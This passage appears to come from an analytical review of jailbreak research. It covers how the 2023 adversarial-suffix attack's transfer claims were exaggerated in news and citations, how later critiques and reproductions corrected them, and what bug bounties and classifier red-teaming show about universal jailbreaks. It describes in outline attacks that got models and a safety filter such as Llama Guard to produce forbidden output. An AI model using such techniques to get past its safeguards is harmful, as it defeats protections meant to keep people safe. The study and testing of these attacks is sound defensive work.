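Zico Kolter, another of the paper's researchers, told the *New York Times* that "there is no obvious solution." He said anyone could create as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time. WIRED made a similar point in the headline of *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, which continues "and No One Knows How to Stop It". The website beSpacific ran an extract from WIRED's report, titled *New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, in which Kolter says there is no known way to patch the weakness.

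These statements are about defence. They could be true even if no suffix had ever transferred, because an attacker who has a model's parameters can build a new suffix each time the developer blocks an old one. A suffix could also work on every chatbot and still be easy to block with a filter. News reports often put the claims about defence and transfer side by side, and a reader could easily take the lack of a defence as further evidence that the attack worked everywhere.

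The claim about defence also had better support. Researchers had spent about ten years trying to protect image classifiers against similar attacks. Zou and colleagues write that developers almost never use the best defences from that work, because these defences are slow, make classifiers less accurate and usually stop only a narrow range of attacks.

Kolter was more cautious about transfer when speaking to specialists. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) warned before a live demonstration on GPT-3.5 that it worked "about half the time" and that GPT-4 was harder. The demonstration worked on the first try. Kolter also said that something had made Claude 2 more robust and that Anthropic had since added it to Claude 1, although a little manual work could still break the model. Kolter was as pessimistic about defence as before. News coverage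 quoted Kolter alongside the strong version of the claims, but the careful version reached mostly people who already knew the field.

### Reports that kept the exception

Several writers for a general audience did report the attack's success rates. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* gives the rates for four commercial models and describes Claude 2 as the one exception, at 2.1%. But it wrongly says that a suffix that worked on both Vicuna models would transfer to GPT-3.5 87.9% of the time, a rate that no single string in the paper's table reached.

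A Mashable article from the day of publication survives as a repost, Creative Collaboration's *Researchers jailbreak AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude* (2023). The headline names Claude, and the opening sentence says that the right string will turn "just about any chatbot" evil. The article later gives evidence against this claim, reporting the 2.1% and calling Claude the most resistant model, but anyone who stopped reading at the opening sentence got only the strong version.

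Mashable also tried the published strings on ChatGPT and couldn't get them to work. Its writer suggested that OpenAI might already have patched the problem or that the researchers might have altered the strings before publishing them. The test was informal, and either explanation is plausible, but few other reports mention any attempt to test the strings.

The security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* originally quoted the project website's statement about ChatGPT, Bard and Claude without giving success rates. About two hours after the post appeared, a reader commented with figures from the technology site The Register. Schneier has since corrected the post by adding those figures, including the 2.1%, and noting that the attack transferred "to a lesser extent" to commercial models. The same reader also cited The Register's report that a Google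 researcher had said Bard did not reproduce the paper's examples, and that Kolter had replied that some randomness was involved.

Discover Magazine's *Adversarial Attack Makes ChatGPT Produce Objectionable Content* kept a different qualification. It said that the open models used to build the attack were closely related to the private ones, and that attacks were already known to transfer between such models. Few readers of the other reports would have guessed that the success on ChatGPT might be a special case.

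Some formats have little space for a success rate. The software company Promptfoo keeps a database of weaknesses in language models, and its entry for the attack, *Universal Adversarial LLM Jailbreak* (2023), lists both Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 as "affected models". The description adds only that success was higher on GPT-based models. Such lists suit ordinary software, where a version either has a flaw or doesn't, but work badly for an attack whose success rate varies so much between models.

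The SC Magazine headline *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models* also uses "universal" without saying what it covers, and the article lists Claude among the products affected. Fast Company Middle East names Claude too, and points out that its maker wanted to be the industry's "safety-focused" company. It makes a good story when such a company's chatbot fails, which may help explain why Claude appeared in so many of these reports even though it was the most resistant model.

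However, Claude 2 was much more vulnerable to another automated attack, described in Scientific American, in which one chatbot helped write prompts that made others adopt a persona. This attack succeeded 61% of the time on Claude 2, 42.5% on GPT-4 and 35.9% on Vicuna. Vicuna was the hardest of the three to break this way, though it was the easiest model to break with suffixes. The journalists who wrote that people could jailbreak Claude were right, but not about the suffix attack. Taking that attack's 2.1% success rate as a measure of Claude 2's overall safety would have been a worse mistake than theirs.

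### What later papers cite

Researchers have less excuse than journalists for missing a critique, particularly when they study transfer themselves. The table compares four papers on transfer, all written after Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred poorly to many open models.

| Paper | What it says about transfer between language models | Does it cite the critique? |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) | Universal text attacks "have been demonstrated to transfer" | Yes, with "but see" |
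| Huang and colleagues (2025) | GCG's reach is limited, and a new method extends it | Yes, but they reverse the claim it disputed |
| Gupta and colleagues (2025) | Transfer is "similarly well-established" | No |
| Ball and colleagues (2025) | Transfer is "empirically well-established" | No |

The four papers show that specialists, too, can forget a qualification. They were chosen for their subject, so they aren't evidence of how most of the literature describes the result.

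Even a paper that cites the critique may repeat the strong claim elsewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the critique in the introduction and in the survey of earlier work, but in the discussion they write, without qualification, that the 2023 strings "successfully jailbroke" GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Neither the discussion nor the abstract mentions the critique, so the many readers who look only at those sections wouldn't learn that anyone had disputed the result.

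The follow-up paper by Gupta and colleagues doesn't cite the critique, although at least two of its researchers, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had worked on the paper that cited it a year earlier. The omission matters because the follow-up tries to explain why text jailbreaks transfer between models and image jailbreaks don't. If text jailbreaks often fail to transfer too, there is less of a contrast to explain. In the follow-up's own tests, the success of text suffixes varied widely between models, which also suggests that text jailbreaks don't transfer reliably.

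Gupta and colleagues also say that the 2023 attack jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Their references for the first three are 2025 documents about GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is surely careless referencing, but a reader who followed the references could conclude that the suffixes had worked on models that did not exist when the researchers tested the suffixes.

Ball and colleagues describe transfer as "empirically well-established" in both the abstract and the introduction. They write that recent findings "conclusively show" that jailbreaks often transfer, and cite two papers on other kinds of attack. They do not cite the critique by Meade and colleagues, although they cite a paper from March 2026, almost two years after the critique first appeared. Kolter worked on both Ball and colleagues' paper and the original one.

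The phrase has a fair defence, because Ball and colleagues count success on new requests as a kind of transfer, and the evidence for that kind is strong. They also say that nobody yet understands "to what extent" transfer occurs. But their abstract says that suffixes often succeed on requests "and models" they were not optimised for, while their own experiment gave mixed results on models.

### Evidence from biomedicine

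Biomedical researchers have measured both kinds of distortion on a much larger scale. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease also damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis through 242 papers. Four papers with original data supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four received 94% of the citations to these ten papers. Greenberg also found papers that cited a hypothesis as established fact.

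*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. When a press release exaggerated by drawing conclusions about people from animal research, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

The omissions by Gupta and colleagues and by Ball and colleagues resemble the citation bias that Greenberg found. But these are only two papers, not a whole citation network, and Greenberg chose one claim in one small field, so that study doesn't show how often machine learning researchers ignore contrary evidence. Corrections should also come faster in machine learning than in the field Greenberg studied, because papers usually appear online before peer review and other researchers can often rerun an attack within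 days.

The pattern that Sumner and colleagues found fits the 2023 case poorly. Carnegie Mellon's press release was milder than the *New York Times* report, so it can't explain the newspaper's strongest wording. The release was also milder than the caption of the paper's first figure. Sumner and colleagues judged press releases against the papers they described, which doesn't work when the paper itself contains exaggeration. Because their study was observational, it also can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

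### Two later attacks called "universal"

In April 2025 HiddenLayer, an AI security company, announced an attack called Policy Puppetry under the title *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*. The company listed models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and reported that the technique worked on all of them, though some needed an adjusted version. It did not publish a success rate for each model, so readers can't tell whether the attack worked on most requests or only a few. A template adapted to each model is still useful to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than one fixed prompt would be. Some press coverage nevertheless described a single prompt that could get past every major model's safeguards.

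*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti and colleagues, November 2025) provided much more detail. The researchers tried 20 handwritten poems on 25 models from nine developers. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 0% on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers had a model turn 1,200 standard requests into verse, average success rose from about 8% to about 43%.

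The results support the claim that rewriting requests as verse makes many models from different developers more likely to comply. This is a more modest claim than the "universal" in that title suggests, because one of the 25 models resisted every poem, and each request needs its own poem rather than one fixed alteration. The *Guardian* reported both the average result and the two extremes.

### The case for publicity

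Zou and colleagues argued for full disclosure. They reasoned that their method was simple and resembled earlier ones, so any determined team could have found it. They also expected publication to do little extra harm, because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks. They thought the risk would grow as language models began to act on their own, and wanted developers and researchers to understand it before then.

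Disclosure led to some fixes, though it is unclear how many. The Center for AI Safety reported that the companies had taken "preliminary measures". Kolter thought they had done little more than block the exact string published in the press. Some months later, ChatGPT started to cut off and withdraw its replies to the attack. Kolter suspected that OpenAI had added a moderation system and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, but he could not confirm this.

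There is less evidence that the publicity brought in money. The newsletter invited researchers who wanted to work on defences to apply for free time on the Center's computing cluster. But the Center had already provided computing power for the original paper, so the invitation doesn't show that the result attracted new funds.

The best argument for publicity is that people were starting to use language models in places where an attack could do real damage. Kolter's example was Llama Guard, a model that Meta released in December 2023 to judge whether text is safe. On the day of its release, Kolter's team used GCG to find a string that made Llama Guard label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe, and the same string worked on other requests. The attack didn't have to transfer from another model, because Meta had published Llama Guard's parameters. Companies that relied on such a filter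 needed to know that it could be attacked this way.

This argument doesn't require the strong version of the claims. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage than accurate ones. Popular Science reported both that the suffixes had mostly failed on Claude 2 and that developers would probably struggle to stop new ones.

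## How do exaggerated attack claims get corrected?

Other researchers usually correct exaggerated attack claims by running the attack on more models or scoring its results more strictly. The original paper mostly stays unchanged, so readers have to find the correction themselves. A dedicated critique of the 2023 suffixes appeared after nine months, and a journal published it after just over two years. Researchers retest attacks, but seldom try as hard as they do when breaking defences. An attack on a commercial chatbot may also soon become impossible to repeat.

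### Four routes to a correction

The most thorough way to correct an exaggerated claim is to write a paper testing that claim, as Meade and colleagues did for the adversarial suffixes. They also reran part of the original experiment and got similar results. This made their critique more convincing, because readers could otherwise have blamed the poor transfer they found on a badly run attack.

A benchmark reruns many attacks under the same conditions, which is a good way to check whether new attacks beat older ones. In the image benchmark by Wang and colleagues, three gradient-based methods had average success rates of 31–36%, compared with 38.3% for an older method, MI-FGSM. A separate critique of each would hardly have been worth writing. But a benchmark gives every attack much the same settings, so an attack that needs different ones may look weaker than it is.

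Some corrections come from researchers who were using the attack for another purpose. Zhang and colleagues ran GCG only as a comparison for their own method and reported in an appendix that it transferred poorly. Rylan Schaeffer's team, by contrast, devoted a paper to its failure to find transferable jailbreak images. Many failures of this kind are probably never published, because a team whose attack doesn't work can try another.

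Researchers also revise their own claims. Lu and colleagues soon overturned their finding about stop signs and detectors, and Meade and colleagues gave their critique a more careful title. Both groups, though, were revising criticisms of attack claims. The nearest equivalent for the suffix attack itself is a more careful talk that Kolter gave five months after the paper.

### Two years for one correction

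| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zou and colleagues publish the suffix attack |
| October 2023 | Zhang and colleagues report weak transfer in an appendix |
| December 2023 | Kolter gives a more cautious account of transfer in a talk |
| April 2024 | Meade and colleagues post their critique online |
| July 2024 | They submit it to a journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* |
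| January 2025 | They submit a revised version |
| August 2025 | The journal publishes it under a new title |

The journal's process took 13 of the 16 months between the critique's first appearance and its publication. Anyone could read the critique in the meantime, which limited the harm from the delay, but people can more easily dismiss a paper that no reviewer has approved. By August 2025, the critique's 13 open models were all more than a year old. Huang and colleagues' stronger method dates from that year.

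Researchers tested the sticker attack on stop signs against object detectors within months, because the test needed only published pictures and videos. A test of similar attacks on several commercial cars needed the cars themselves and came only in 2024.

### Do attack papers lack opponents?

Researchers try to break defences that others have published. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences from one machine learning conference and got past most of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did much the same to recent defences for language models. Researchers have more incentive to do this than to check whether an attack works on other models, because breaking a defence gives them a new attack to publish, while finding that an attack fails gives them only a negative result.

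Claims about attacks are usually harder to refute than claims about defences. A defence paper typically claims that attacks of a certain kind will fail, and one successful attack refutes that. One failure would likewise refute the claim that an attack works on every model, but few attack papers claim that. Most report success rates on named models, and a failure on another model doesn't contradict those. If an attack fails in a critic's test, its inventors can also say that the critic ran it badly, which is harder to say of an attack that worked.

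There is some evidence that critics concentrate on defences. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites five works in machine learning security that challenged earlier research. At least four criticise a defence or a method for protecting private data. However, the five are examples rather than a survey of the field.

Researchers do retest attack claims, however. Their retests of master faces, road-sign attacks, jailbreaks by translation and adversarial images on commercial services each narrowed the original claim. Researchers who invent new attacks also routinely run older ones for comparison, which makes them natural critics of earlier attack papers.

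Researchers promoting a new method have a reason to understate how well the old one works, because the comparison makes their own look better. But they don't always do this. Huang and colleagues were promoting a new method and still showed how strong the best GCG suffixes can be.

The asymmetry is therefore real but smaller than it first appears. Researchers who propose a new attack mostly check whether it is stronger than the old one, and less often whether the old one works on as many models as claimed. None of these studies counted how often researchers retest each kind of paper, so the size of the asymmetry is unknown.

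### What happens when someone reruns the code?

A critic can work much faster with the original code, but often it is unavailable or doesn't run. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Many of these papers aren't about attacks on models, so the results describe practices in security research in general.

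Only 298 of the papers, or 40%, came with code. Olszewski and colleagues spent up to an hour getting each program to work and up to ten hours training a model when one was needed. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. Of the programs they tried, 56% did not run and 20% reproduced the published results. Most of the rest ran but lacked files, settings or usable output, including one that printed only "DONE!" although its paper claimed a gain in performance.

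Olszewski and colleagues reproduced the results of 59 of the 744 papers, or about 8%. For another 11, the programs produced results that didn't match the paper. Outsiders couldn't check the results of most of the others, which doesn't mean those results were wrong.

#### Badges for working code

Some security conferences now try to prevent exaggerated claims through artifact evaluation, in which a committee tests the code and data (the artifacts) of accepted papers and awards badges. Taking part is voluntary. In 2022, USENIX Security received 114 artifact submissions. It certified that the code worked for 98 of them and that it reproduced the paper's results for 65.

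Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant rise (p = 0.068) in the share of papers with code after 2020, when USENIX became the first of the four conferences to introduce a committee to evaluate code. This is weak evidence against such committees, because the other three conferences had none during the period studied. At USENIX, code that had gone through the committee seemed more likely to run.

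In a follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked 2,009 papers on all areas of security from four other conferences, two of which had run artifact evaluation committees since 2017. They could reproduce the results of only 3.9%. At ACSAC, one of the two conferences with committees, authors submitted over 90% of their artifacts for evaluation, and evaluated artifacts were more likely to run. WiSec, the other conference with a committee, did about as well as the two without.

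Even a perfect artifact evaluation committee would probably not have caught the exaggeration in the suffix case, because a badge certifies that the code produces the paper's numbers on the models the paper tested, and the dispute was about other models.

#### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt by AI agents

Published jailbreaks seem to hold up well when someone rebuilds them. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reimplement 30 jailbreaks from papers that appeared between October 2023 and December 2025. One agent turned each paper into a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan line by line. The team then ran each attack on a model from its original paper, with the same set of requests and, where possible, the same judge.

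On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and 18 of the 30 were within 5 points of it.

The average is slightly too favourable, because an attack got a second round of repairs only if it fell more than 10 points short of its published rate. Six attacks did, by an average of 16.2 points. Without those repairs, the overall average would still have been close, at about 2 points below the published rates.

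The attacks worked much better when the agents had the inventors' code. Fang and colleagues also had the agents reproduce five of the attacks from the papers alone. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, GTA, the success rate was 48.6 percentage points lower without the code. Someone who rebuilt GTA from its description and got about half the published success rate might easily have wrongly accused its inventors of exaggerating.

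A replication that matches a published success rate also repeats any weakness in the original measurement, such as a lenient judge. Fang and colleagues learned more about how widely the attacks work by running all 30 on ten models with the same requests and judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model on which half of the attacks never worked. One attack succeeded on all of the requests to Qwen3-14B, 94% of those to GPT-5.1 and none of those to GPT-OSS-120B.

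Fang and colleagues describe this as limited transferability, although some of the attacks rewrite their prompts in response to the target's replies, so the term doesn't quite have its usual meaning here. Still, the results show that an accurate success rate on one model can be a very poor guide to the rate on another. The 30 attacks didn't include GCG because the system doesn't yet handle white-box attacks.

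The agents took 28 minutes on average to rebuild an attack. People usually have to add each new attack to a test suite by hand, which can take weeks or months, so shared benchmarks have struggled to keep up. Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, were meant to make results comparable. According to Fang and colleagues, HarmBench offers clearer threat models and scoring for automated attacks, while JailbreakBench emphasises runnable attacks and fixed test settings so that researchers can track progress over time. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that automating the rebuilding of attacks could also help people who want to misuse them.

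### Targets that change or disappear

An exact replication needs the same model, but the company behind a commercial chatbot can change the model at any time without telling anyone. If a suffix that worked in 2023 fails two years later, an outsider usually can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the company has since blocked the suffix, retrained the model or put a filter in front of it.

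Companies also retire old models. Anthropic no longer offers Claude 2 and Google no longer offers PaLM 2, so nobody outside those companies can repeat two of the five tests in the original suffix paper. This makes it equally hard to check the strong version of the claim and the best-known evidence against it, the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2.

Small details can change an attack's results even when the model stays the same. ISA, one of the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, had a success rate of 56% instead of the published 72%, although the rebuilt code followed the original's logic. They suspect differences in settings that papers often leave out, such as the default limit on reply length or the way the service formats messages.

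Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can still repeat the tests that Meade and colleagues ran on it. Researchers who attack a commercial model can at least record the exact version and date, and save every reply. Others can then rescore the replies under stricter rules, even after the company has withdrawn the model.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the shift from small classifiers to large language models has made research problems less clearly defined and harder to measure. The definitions of universality support this, because only the one for text depends on a judgement about harm. However, the work of Fang and colleagues suggests that one part of evaluation, getting other people's attacks to run, is becoming much easier.

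### A conference track for refutations

Most machine learning research appears at conferences, which generally have no procedure for correcting a paper after accepting it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that journals can publish corrections or force a retraction, whereas conferences leave both to the authors. Critics have to respond on social media, on comment pages or in less prominent venues. For example, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply to the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features, has 2% as many citations as the original. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since a short reply would probably get fewer citations than the original wherever it appeared.

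Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. It would have its own reviewing standards, involve the criticised paper's authors in the review, and link each accepted critique to that paper. They preferred this name to "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible while the account of it is misleading. The suffix case is a good example of this.

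They discuss three objections:

- **Critics can already publish.** The main tracks of these conferences have accepted critical papers and even given them awards. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers often don't care about the work under criticism, or have ties to it. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. The suffix critique is a point for the objectors, because it reached a peer-reviewed journal without any special track.
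- **The track would attract petty or hostile papers.** Their answer is to reject submissions about minor errors or matters of credit, and to give the original authors a right of reply.
- **The refutations may be wrong.** In one case, critics reported that a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest stricter review, perhaps with several rounds of discussion.

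The third and most serious objection is that a track that rewards refutations would give critics one more reason to overstate them. Two of the critiques in this history, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* and *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, had titles that went beyond their evidence.

By early December 2026, no major machine learning conference appears to have adopted a track under the proposed name. Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal at NeurIPS 2025, and a year later the conference introduced something similar by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), this is the first time the Challenge has given reproducibility research a dedicated place at a major machine learning conference. The announcement presents the track as the next step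 in the Challenge's history and doesn't mention the proposal.

The new track accepts confirmations as well as failures to reproduce a result, which should reduce the incentive to overstate. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. A journal has to accept each paper first, and the papers don't appear in the conference proceedings. They must also concern claims published in 2025 or later, so a new critique of the 2023 suffix paper wouldn't qualify.

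The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers, due for presentation in Sydney on 10 December. One is a critique by Schaeffer and two colleagues of min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next word. It received an Outstanding Paper Award and is apparently the critique that the proposal had offered as a sample submission, so the track does accept refutations. Judging by the titles, one of the 16 papers re-examines a defence that protects photographs of people against AI editing, and none re-examines an attack, though 16 papers are too few to show that the track neglects attacks.

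A track at ICPC 2027, a software engineering conference on program comprehension, accepts a broader range of work. Its *Call for Papers* invites replications and negative results, including the failed attempts that came before a published success. The same practice would be useful for GCG because the search gives such different results from one run to the next. If a paper reports only the best suffix, readers can't tell how many attempts it took to find it.

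## Does every deployed model have some universal jailbreak?

Every deployed model probably has some universal jailbreak, but nobody has shown this. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. In mid-2026, several groups attacked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and at least two sets of tests found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects someone to find one for Fable 5 eventually. Each of these results concerns only one system.

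Because a failed search settles very little, the value of each result depends on who searched, for how long and under what rules.

### Every system AISI attacked

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the developer's policies forbid. AISI says its jailbreaks reliably extracted such answers, and that the answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, though it may have tested the safeguards of only some of them. Even if AISI had picked 30 systems at random and jailbroken all of them, up to about 9.5% of systems could still be resistant, at 95% confidence.

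The effort needed to jailbreak some systems has risen steeply. AISI compares two systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second. The 10 minutes slightly understate the effort for the first system, because the expert used a publicly known weakness that someone else had spent time discovering. For the second system, the expert had to invent a new attack.

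Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended topics. Davies says finding a jailbreak takes 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. All these times are for specialists. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one.

### What a jailbreak has to do to count

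A prize for a universal jailbreak needs a rule that a judge can apply, usually that one approach must get one named product to answer a fixed list of dangerous questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and covered only Codex Desktop. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, count any prompting approach, including an automated one, so the attacker can write a different prompt for each question.

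In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas. Each area has 72 requests.

The same attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an attack works on 90% of the questions in an area, and each result is independent. Its chance of working on every question in a list is 35% for ten questions, 43% for eight and 59% for five, but it would almost certainly pass the 75% test. Anthropic's 2025 definition requires success on the "vast majority" of queries, while a 2026 follow-up paraphrases this as "a majority". The prizes in both cases depended on a fixed list.

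The developer and blogger Simon Willison objected in 2025 that a jailbreak which answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues set a stricter standard because they are concerned with non-experts who need correct help at many steps. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. Willison's objection still applies to an attacker who needs only one answer. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, and an attacker who gets stuck can try another jailbreak or another model.

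### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more about such tests than most developers. For the first large test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

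They sent in 113 reports. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions by that standard, and none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five.

That is a strong result, with two large qualifications. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it as a product. The result also applies only to individual reports. Four reports answered even the most resistant question at half detail, so participants who pooled their jailbreaks would have had an answer of that standard to every question. Those answers may have been less useful than their scores suggest, since Sharma and colleagues think many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the scoring than by defeating the safeguards.

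Anthropic then opened a version with eight questions to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it, and four teams won a total of $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with one that Anthropic called borderline. The two tests had different questions and rules, so the second result doesn't mean that the first test was badly run. But it does show that a failed search by 183 people is weak evidence that the next few hundred will fail too.

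In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report tests of several later Anthropic designs. The table's first row shows the older design, retuned to refuse far fewer harmless requests than the prototype did. The third column counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at half detail.

| Safeguard | Queries sent by testers | Answered more than five questions | Answered all eight |
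|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheaper two-stage version of that check | 569,000 | 5 | none at full detail |

The testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks on the older design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one on its successor took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that the successor had about half as many serious failures per query, but the numbers are too small to be sure. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious failures on average, with about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer.

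The hours also cover only the testers who succeeded. If nine testers gave up after 50 hours each and the tenth succeeded after 27, the discovery time would be 27 hours, although the group had spent 477 in total.

The last row matters most for the claim that every model has a universal jailbreak. In the bounty programme, nobody got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who saw only the bounty results would have wrongly concluded that this system had none.

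The final design, which flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, went through more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. This is much better evidence than the 2025 result, because people could actually use the system. But the standard has changed. The four universal jailbreaks on the older design had to reach half the detail of an unprotected model, while the claim for the last two designs is that no attack matched an unprotected model's detail on all eight questions. An attack that met the older standard by answering all eight at half detail wouldn't contradict that claim.

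### Prizes without published results

Other prizes have produced less public evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares seven companies. Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, while Google's programme for reporting abuse excluded jailbreaks and DeepSeek had no bounty. So the models that outsiders have searched hardest under bounty programmes are mostly those whose developers already take the problem seriously.

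OpenAI began with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-question challenge for ChatGPT agent, and followed it with programmes for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The GPT-5 programme offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer every question, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Offering more for a single prompt is a sensible way to separate a universal jailbreak from a collection of narrow ones.

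In July 2026 OpenAI turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) sets out the terms but doesn't say whether anyone had won before. Participants apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The higher reward could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that OpenAI now thinks them more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many people took part, how many hours they spent and what partial successes they had.

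Selection could bias the results in either direction. The programmes favour experienced attackers, who are better at this than most people, but they miss anyone who would rather keep a jailbreak than report it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people who get paid at a set threshold have little reason to look for a stronger attack.

### Models with no known universal jailbreak

Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the most prominent candidate for an exception. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity capabilities. AISI's failure is notable because it had broken every system it reported on in 2025, but this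 is Anthropic's account, and Anthropic does not say how many of the hours were AISI's.

Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because of a report that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards. The dispute that followed was partly about words. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

- a minor one gets the model to do something that the safeguards block only as a precaution
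- a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour
- a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic put the Amazon finding in the first group because weaker models that were already available could do the same things. When the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

A company has an interest in a strict definition. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a similar argument over a researcher's claim. It notes that developers tend to reserve "jailbreak" for a complete and reliable bypass, while researchers often apply it to any method that gets restricted output, so both sides can be right about the same finding. Anthropic afterwards published a draft severity scale in which universality is one of four factors to score, along with how much the jailbreak adds to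 an attacker's existing tools, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This seems better than a yes-or-no verdict.

In an independent comparison from July 2026, Timm and colleagues combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by an experienced tester. The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one area and the estimated cost of finding a universal one by random search.

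| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, though the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same tests, also withstood all 1,500.

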